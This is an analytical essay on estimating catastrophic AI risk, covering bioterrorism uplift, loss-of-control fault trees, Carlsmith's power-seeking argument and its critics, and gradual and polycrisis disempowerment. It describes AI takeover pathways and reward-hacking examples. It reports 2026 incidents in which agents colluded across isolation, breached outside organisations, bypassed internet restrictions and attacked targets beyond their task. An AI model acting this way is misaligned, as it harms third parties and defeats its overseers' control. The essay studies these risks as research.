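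Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished tasks related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and more numerous. The test was in early 2025, so the result doesn't apply to more recent models.

The model solved 40% of the tasks on operational security, such as avoiding discovery, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that AI tests focus much more on exploitation, so a company could be testing its models mostly on the skills where they help attackers least.

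However, success on a task isn't the same as a reduction in cost. Rodriguez and colleagues want to combine success rates with other measures, such as time saved, into a single score, but they mainly report success rates, along with a colour-coded chart of possible cost reductions. They also don't estimate harm. Halving the cost of an attack might double the number of attacks, or barely increase it if fear of arrest is what holds attackers back.

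Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because analysts can define and combine them in the same way for every kind of risk. To add up costs, analysts would have to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that costs may give a simpler idea of uplift, and they consider the two approaches complementary. For instance, an expert could use the cost of an attack to help estimate how many attacks a group can afford each year.

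### The chance of a deliberate epidemic

Cybercrime happens every day, so analysts have at least some data for a baseline. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an event with no precedent, an epidemic caused on purpose by one person or a group of up to five acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. The report counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

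The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles, including the risk of being caught
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release turns into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti doesn't start from a benchmark score. The report imagines a trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also supposes that AI helps people draw up attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. Righetti estimates the effect if AI reached both thresholds and nobody took further precautions. Six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates:

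| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

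The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both columns, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic and how deadly it would be. Someone who thinks the risk with AI is much higher than 1% will therefore usually also think the risk without it is higher than 0.15%. This is why the large overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

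Intent matters as much as ability in this model. AI increases the number of people who could make a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people aren't trained biologists, and Righetti assumes such people are much less likely to try. For graduates in science and engineering, the assumed rate of attempts is 0.03 per million people a year without AI and 0.06 with it, compared with 0.3 for people with PhDs in laboratory biology. Righetti calls the evidence on intent weak and notes that experts disagree about it.

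The share who would succeed also depends on how long people keep trying. Using past terrorist plots and a survey of experts, Righetti estimated that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. As a rough check, the report compares this with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. If most people would quit within a few months, AI that helps only the most persistent would increase the risk much less than AI that gives quick results.

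The reviewers' estimates were similar to Righetti's, though somewhat lower for the scenario with AI. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers could see Righetti's analysis, so its figures may have influenced their answers. Murray and colleagues worry about the same bias in the experts who reviewed SaferAI's baselines.

Righetti says the result is better seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI, because it leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person. If AI also helps people identify more dangerous viruses, the estimate rises from 14,000 expected deaths a year to 50,000, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

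Better tests of AI models would remove only part of this uncertainty. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that credible baselines are hard to set in biology. They mentioned uncertain data, differences between environments, and practical laboratory knowledge that people seldom write down.

The historical record doesn't settle the baseline either. If the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of going 50 years without one. If the annual chance were 1%, there would still be about a 61% chance of doing so.

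## Can loss of control to an AI system be estimated this way?

SaferAI's cybercrime models start from past attacks, and Righetti's estimate of a deliberate epidemic starts from the number of people who could make a virus. A catastrophic loss of control to an AI system has no such starting point, because it has never happened and so has no base rate. The risk without AI is also zero, so a ratio between the risk with AI and the risk without it has no meaning.

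The lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that there won't be one. People able to start an epidemic have existed for decades, but AI systems able to overpower humanity have not. Collecting better evidence may be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect experiments typically require building powerful AI, which increases the risk if the risk is real.

Analysts can still list the steps that would have to happen for people to lose control of an AI system, then ask which steps they can quantify.

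### A fault tree without probabilities

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a fault tree for one loss-of-control scenario. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It produces more and more intelligent successors until one is far more intelligent than humans in every respect (a superintelligence). This system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take over the world, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

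The top event has two causes joined by an AND gate, so it occurs only if a superintelligence gains the advantage and its actions are unsafe. Each cause requires three conditions.

| For the system to gain the advantage | For its actions to be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People create a seed AI | The system doesn't make its own goals safe |
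| Containment fails | Nothing deters it from acting unsafely |

All six conditions must hold for this kind of catastrophe to happen, so preventing any one of them prevents it. The tree includes many ways to meet some of them. The seed AI could be a new design, such as a system with roughly human-level intelligence or one that is good only at AI research. It could also be a copy of a human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running it. The self-improvement could be too fast for anyone to intervene, or slow enough for people to respond. In either case, it could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software.

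The branch on human attempts to make the goals safe is the most detailed. Barrett and Baum distinguish attempts that rely on mathematical proof, attempts that train the system towards safe goals while it improves, and all other attempts. Each type can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during the period of self-improvement. This gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 endpoints.

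They then add decisions people could make, which turns parts of the tree into an influence diagram (a Bayesian network with extra nodes for choices). Review boards could stop dangerous projects from creating a seed AI. Encouraging safety research could affect all 30 endpoints, though not equally. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with an AI that improves itself slowly, but by definition not with one that does so fast.

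Barrett and Baum treated every event in the tree as either true or false and assigned no probabilities, because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They listed four types of safety measure that designers could build into the seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay stable, and openness to correction. They weren't sure whether all four would have to fail for this line of defence to fail, or whether one failure would be enough, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?".

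That uncertainty can matter more than any of the missing probabilities. Suppose each of the four measures has an independent 0.5 chance of failing. The defence fails about 6% of the time if one working measure is enough, and about 94% of the time if all four must work. More accurate figures for the individual measures wouldn't help much until somebody works out which gate is right.

The explanation of containment has a similar problem. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence, they write that the system gains its advantage only if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. The second version makes more sense, since a contained superintelligence hasn't taken over anything. Software that calculated the risk from the first version would overestimate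 it.

The tree is most useful as a checklist of possible safeguards. It covers only systems that become superintelligent by improving themselves, so an analyst who expects humans to lose power to many moderately superhuman systems would need a different tree.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities to a broader version of the argument. His scenario concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how having power over people would affect those plans. It doesn't require a sudden jump in intelligence or a single dominant system.

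Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. Such a system would actively work against the people trying to stop it, which makes the danger different from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it has no goal of spreading.

He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, given that all the earlier ones were:

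| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
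| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is a forecast of technical progress, which Carlsmith took partly from his colleagues' research and didn't defend in the report. His main doubt about the second is that people might do most useful work with collections of specialised systems that don't plan in the relevant sense.

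Whether the third premise is true depends on how safe a system needs to be. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to make a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system is safe in practice if it doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and he is much less sure how hard that is to achieve. Tests might reveal most problems before deployment, but companies might deploy a doubtful system because it is very profitable or because their competitors have one.

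On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expects smaller failures, or "warning shots", to come first and give people a chance to react. The threshold of $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Disempowering humanity would be another large step beyond that. A system would need resources such as money, computing power and human or automated labour, some of which take time to acquire and are hard to hide. It would also face human opponents with AI systems of their own. But Carlsmith thinks a world in which people had let AI failures cause $1 trillion in damage would be in serious trouble.

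Carlsmith considers the sixth premise nearly certain, though it is partly a moral judgement. Barrett and Baum assumed the opposite in their model, that a superintelligence with power over humanity is a catastrophe only if it uses that power badly. Two analysts could therefore expect the same events and still report different risks.

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't break the new estimate down by premise, but raising just the two 40% figures to 57% would bring the product above 10%.

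The total is very sensitive to such changes. If every premise is ten percentage points more likely, with the last one capped at 100%, the total is 12.7%. If every premise is ten points less likely, it is 1.6%. The first result is about eight times the second, although few people could say with confidence whether the chance that alignment is hard is 30%, 40% or 50%. Adding ten points to a single premise has the largest effect when its original probability is low. The total rises to 6.4% if the points are added to either of the 40% premises, but only to 5.8% if they are added to the 80% one.

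When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, he got totals from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, partly because detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, and partly because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

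### Does multiplying make the estimate too low?

Some critics think Carlsmith's method itself makes his estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies.

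People who want to seem reasonable rarely give a probability close to 0% or 100%. If they break a claim into *n* steps and give each a probability of about 50%, the overall probability will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the claim is. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, so Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Soares's example of the fallacy is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to win.

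Multiplying Carlsmith's figures is sound because they are conditional, like SaferAI's, but the conditions are hard to imagine. Someone who estimates the fifth premise has to picture a world where misaligned systems have already done $1 trillion in damage and people evidently failed to respond to earlier warnings. Such a world probably has deeper problems that make the next step likely too. Soares therefore thinks the later probabilities should often be close to 100%.

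Another objection is that catastrophe might not need these particular steps. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Kaj Sotala, 2018) describes several routes by which an AI system could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. If there were five independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%.

Soares also argues that survival, not catastrophe, may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would estimate humanity's chance of survival at only 22.5%. These aren't Soares's figures, but they show that the same cautious habit can produce a very high or very low risk estimate, depending on which outcome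 the analyst divides into steps.

Carlsmith had already listed the same biases in his report, called his estimate a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He also tried a version with only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the versions consistent, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

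In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do require many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of those events. The analyst needs to divide an argument into its natural steps, and if one underlying factor drives several of them, such as how competently governments respond, that factor should be its own step. Carlsmith doubts that his premises miss many routes, since almost any story of an AI takeover includes the $1 trillion in damage and the disempowerment. He doesn't believe that the routes he left out account for more than half of the risk, and even if they accounted for exactly half, his 5% estimate would only rise to 10%.

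Soares's own estimate for the three-premise version is 77%. He reached it by multiplying too, so the method alone can't explain the gap:

| | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 9% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 55% |
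| All three | 5% | 77% | 100%, before rounding |

The last column uses the same logarithms as SaferAI's cyber models. More than half of the gap comes from what happens after people deploy a misaligned system. Soares thinks an AI able to do $1 trillion in damage would probably also be able to kill everyone, so there may never be a trillion-dollar warning shot. If there is one, he expects people to fail to make good use of it. He points to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost about $10 trillion. He predicted that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

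Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but replied that the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had strong effects on nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such a partial disaster very unlikely.

Splitting the argument seems to have some effect on its own. When Soares estimated all six premises, he got 69% instead of 77%, and concluded that he had probably not escaped the fallacy either. The choice of steps therefore matters, but that eight-point difference is small compared with the 72 points between him and Carlsmith, which come mainly from disagreement about the world.

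### Are the premises too generous?

Other critics think 5% is too high. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for the third and fourth premises is weak. He challenges the idea behind both, that power is useful for so many goals that many kinds of AI system will seek it. He doesn't offer figures of his own.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

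- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world.

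Supporters of Carlsmith's argument reply that AI systems might not share these scruples. Developers can't write down exactly what they value, so they reward a system for something similar, which the system may learn to pursue instead. In one experiment, an AI agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

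Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but he does not accept that they will grow to the necessary size. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. The most striking examples of error come from very simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about morality and about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

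That answer shows that the model understands the objection. It is weaker evidence of how a system would behave during a long task, since a system can know a rule without following it. The answer also doesn't undermine Thorstad's broader point that nobody has shown that familiar kinds of error turn into a desire for total control. Mathematicians have tried to prove that most goals favour power, or at least keeping one's options open, but he argues that their theorems don't establish the third claim either.

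His doubts would greatly lower Carlsmith's estimate. If someone persuaded by them cut the probabilities of the third and fourth premises to 10% each, the calculation would give 0.2%.

### Mapping the disagreements

Estimates run from a fraction of a percent to 77%, and one response is to work out exactly where people disagree instead of looking for a single number. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) partly does this by matching Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims that people can check separately. One such claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

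The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed some of the crucial disagreements about AI risk. The project's members reviewed the literature, consulted experts and drew a much larger map of hypotheses and the links between them. They also built a first software version of the map that accepts probability estimates.

The map runs roughly from causes to outcomes. It starts with questions about progress in hardware, AI and neuroscience, and about whether developers are racing each other. These feed into questions about how people might build AI with human-level abilities, how suddenly it might improve, and whether training might give it goals that nobody intended. Safety work could prevent a disaster either by getting the system's goals right in advance or by correcting them along the way. The map ends with two kinds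 of failure, one in which a single AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and one in which people lose control gradually.

An arrow on the map means that information about one variable should change one's estimate of the next, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI will act like an agent should think it more likely that the AI would try to modify itself or design a successor. If this also turns out to be feasible, very rapid progress becomes more likely, and so does a catastrophe.

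Linked variables address part of Soares's complaint, because one factor can influence many later steps. They can also show that a large disagreement comes from a single question. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 60% if AI improves suddenly and 10% if it improves gradually. The first thinks a sudden improvement has an 80% chance, and the second thinks it has a 20% chance. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are then 50% and 20%, and the whole difference comes from how likely they think a sudden improvement is.

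The project planned to collect expert estimates, combine them in a Monte Carlo simulation, and let users replace any figure with their own. This makes the model a good tool for comparing opinions, but it can't supply the missing evidence. Because the model has dozens of linked variables, it also needs many more conditional probabilities than Carlsmith's six. Its structure is open to dispute too, and the team acknowledged from the start that many of its items were contentious.

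### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, nearly all the evidence on these premises came from small experiments and analogies. In 2026, AI agents belonging to leading companies broke into outside systems without permission.

The largest case was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's own agents, which were being tested on their hacking ability, probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

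In another case, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These incidents bear on Carlsmith's early premises. Hundreds of agents worked together on a plan that nobody had given them, so the planning in the first premise looks much less speculative than it did in 2021. The second premise is also hard to doubt, because companies are competing to build and sell such agents. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures raises the estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%.

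The third premise is harder to judge. The developers didn't want their agents to attack Hugging Face and failed to prevent it, which suggests that agents are difficult to make safe in practice. But this happened during a hacking test rather than ordinary use, and Anthropic's cases involved human mistakes in setting up the tests. Suppose incidents like these are three times as likely if the third premise is true as if it is false. The premise's probability then rises from 40% to 67%, which raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 8.6%. For someone who is also certain of the first two premises, the total rises to about 16%. The factor of three is invented, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a number close to one.

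Thorstad published his paper a month before the attack, and his distinctions help interpret it. The agents gained unauthorized access because it was useful for something else. That is a small example of his second claim, that AI agents will pursue a kind of power. It also shows why a model's polite answers in conversation aren't enough to rule out such behavior. But the attack is little evidence for his third claim, because trying to find out how a test is scored is very different from trying to rule humanity.

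Tests can at least supply a frequency for one early step. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The figure for an earlier model was 6.3%. An analyst could use such a figure for that step in a pathway, but it would apply only to that model in that simulation. With the safeguards on, or with different instructions, the figure might be much lower.

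There is little evidence about the fourth and fifth premises. The known incidents caused far less than $1 trillion in damage, and the companies contained them. No test shows how often an unauthorised break-in would grow into a lasting loss of human control.

The companies' reactions bear on the dispute about warning shots. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the company paused more of its work (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Carlsmith could point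 out that a company gave up a product because of a warning, and Soares that the problem came back within weeks of the first pause.

A year without incidents would also be hard to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice and stop, so warning shots might become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. Still, anyone who raises their estimate after an incident has to lower it at least a little after a period without one, because otherwise no observation could count against the argument.

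### Newer models of loss of control

Recent work on risk modelling has not produced a successor to Carlsmith's calculation. Jackson and colleagues cover only parts of the loss-of-control problem in their 2026 review. They find that research on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, with few methods for estimating how likely scenarios are or comparing their importance.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that people or AI systems write detailed narratives of how a catastrophe could happen, and that analysts use them to judge how likely and how severe such events are. Those judgements are the inputs to a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which both the number of disasters and the size of each loss are random. One type of narrative has to include an earlier event or action that would have prevented the loss if it had gone differently, which shows where somebody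 could intervene. But the rate of disasters would still come from people's judgement of the stories, so for loss of control it would be no better grounded than Carlsmith's percentages.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) largely avoids the question of probability. Loss of control is one of its four classes of scenario, along with concentration of power and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Within each class, it selects scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood, and matches them to the capabilities people would need to respond. A government can use this method without deciding whether Soares or Thorstad is right. Where possible, the scenarios have a clear trigger or a tangible harm, which makes it easier to tell when a crisis has begun and where to intervene, but a gradual loss of control might have no clear starting point.

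## What if the harm builds up through many interacting causes?

An event tree has to start with an event, but a gradual loss of control may not start with one. Several causes may also act at once, so no single chain contains them all. Effects can also loop back to their causes, which fault trees and event trees can't show. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance.

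Harm can also weaken the defences against later harm. In the fault tree for a long blackout, recovery had a 0.4 chance of failing, and the blackout had a probability of 0.28. If a year of smaller crises exhausts the engineers and raises the chance of failed recovery to 0.6, the probability of the blackout increases to 0.42, even though the attackers are no more skilled.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls risks of this kind systemic and points out that they can arise even if every AI system works as designed, so an analyst who looks for a failed part may not find one.

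### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes accumulative existential risk from decisive existential risk, which comes from an abrupt event such as a superintelligence taking over. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

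To trace how the disruptions build up, she uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. It has four stages:

1. Perturbation: something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation: the effects spread through connections, as when the failure of one power station spreads through a grid.
3. Amplification: the effects grow as they spread, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the disturbance comes back through a feedback loop.
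4. Transition: beyond a critical threshold, a small extra push abruptly changes the whole system, as a glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters.

She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which also affect one another. The two kinds of risk then differ in three ways:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each cause local problems |
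| Spread | Rapid, through almost every part of society | Selective, through particular groups of institutions |
| Development | Immediate and accelerating | Slow, as disruptions interact and society becomes less able to recover |

Her main example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

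Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable collapse, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The blackouts do so much damage because of what happened before them, which a model of the cyberattack alone would leave out. But an attack that blacks out three continents would probably be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the example doesn't support Kasirzadeh's suggestion that a modest disturbance could be enough to cause one.

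One of the two objections she considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Covid-19 is good evidence that crises spread, but weaker evidence that people couldn't recover from them, since people recovered from most of the disruption it caused.

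The other objection is that nobody can track or predict so many small effects. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that people should monitor how harms compound and watch for critical thresholds. She does not say where those thresholds are or what the early warning signs would look like.

### When two mild risks reinforce each other

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives an example of a feedback loop. Disinformation makes society work less well, which increases unemployment. Unemployment alienates people, and alienated people are more susceptible to disinformation.

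Suppose, with invented numbers, that disinformation and unemployment caused by AI would each do $10 billion of damage on their own. If two analysts studied them separately, their estimates would add up to $20 billion. Now suppose that every dollar of damage from one adds 50 cents to the damage from the other. The initial $10 billion from each adds $5 billion to the other, each of those $5 billion increases adds $2.5 billion to the other, and so on. The damage from each approaches $20 billion, so together they do $40 billion of damage, twice the sum of the separate estimates.

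In general, if every dollar of damage from one adds *k* dollars to the other, the damage from each is *x* = 10 + *kx*, or 10 / (1 − *k*). The total depends heavily on *k*:

| Damage added to the other risk per dollar | Total damage |
|---|---|
| None | $20 billion |
| 20 cents | $25 billion |
| 50 cents | $40 billion |
| 80 cents | $100 billion |
| 90 cents | $200 billion |
| $1 or more | Grows until something outside the model stops it |

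*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar threshold. In its mathematical model, people spread distorted information from an AI system, and developers then retrain the system on the results. The threshold is a value of 1, below which the distortions fade with each cycle and above which they grow.

Feedback also affects which safeguards work best. If each link adds 80 cents per dollar, halving the damage unemployment does on its own reduces the total from $100 billion to $75 billion. Halving the strength of one of the two links instead reduces the total to about $47 billion.

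But a link can also reduce harm. Suppose each dollar of damage from unemployment still adds 50 cents of damage from disinformation, but disinformation also alarms people so much that governments restrict AI. As a result, each dollar of damage from disinformation prevents 40 cents of damage from unemployment. Disinformation then causes $12.5 billion of damage and unemployment causes $5 billion, for a total of $17.5 billion, which is less than the sum of the two separate estimates.

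In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that writers on gradual risks consider only feedback that makes matters worse. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and says that stabilising feedback can contain a problem up to a point, though such feedback plays almost no part in her scenario for 2040.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual catastrophe that doesn't need a trigger. They argue that the economy, governments and culture serve people's interests both because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. If AI does most of the work, the systems no longer need people, and people's deliberate influence weakens too.

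In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies therefore earn much of their money by making what workers want to buy. If AI replaces human labour, most income will no longer go to workers, and companies will have less reason to meet workers' needs.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to states that rely on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Culture has also depended on people. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could preserve such ideas without human believers.

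People might keep their wealth but lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Either could happen without an AI system disobeying anyone. Either could also happen if Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, were false.

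Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may fail to keep each other in check. If people lose their jobs, for example, governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, so the problem would move from the economy to the state. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that influence between institutions can do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Every institution also has the same incentives to replace people with AI.

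Earlier machines destroyed old jobs but also created new ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may do almost any mental work better than a person, including the work in new jobs. Bales is less certain, because AI could make the remaining human tasks more valuable or create tasks that people do best. Even so, unemployment might rise for a time.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are before its government stops needing its citizens' taxes.

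Jedlička objects that this kind of argument assumes technology develops by its own logic while society passively adapts. People would form movements, demand new policies and fight over AI. They might also act long before the technology arrives, just as customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from such upheavals as well as from the technology itself.

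Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace those who refuse to use AI, and governments with AI-powered police and surveillance to stop protests before they have any effect. This explains why resistance might fail once people have lost their economic and political power. It is less convincing about the earlier years, when companies and governments would still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

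### Catastrophe through polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales divides the case for an AI polycrisis into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact, making the total much worse than their sum, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single group dominates the world at first, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI system has limitless ambitions.

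Bales could have argued for the second claim one pair of harms at a time. Instead, Bales looks for harms that weaken society's ability to deal with any problem, and describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and people's willingness to keep responding, as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
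- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

This kind of interaction can make many steps in many pathways more likely at once. The exhausted engineers in the blackout example illustrate this on a small scale.

Bales then describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries might gain extreme and lasting power. People might hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is in control. Or an AI takeover might become easier, because AI systems would already have a lot of power and a weakened society would be slower to notice the danger and respond. Someone who finds this last route convincing should raise some of Carlsmith's later probabilities, not just add a separate risk to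 the total.

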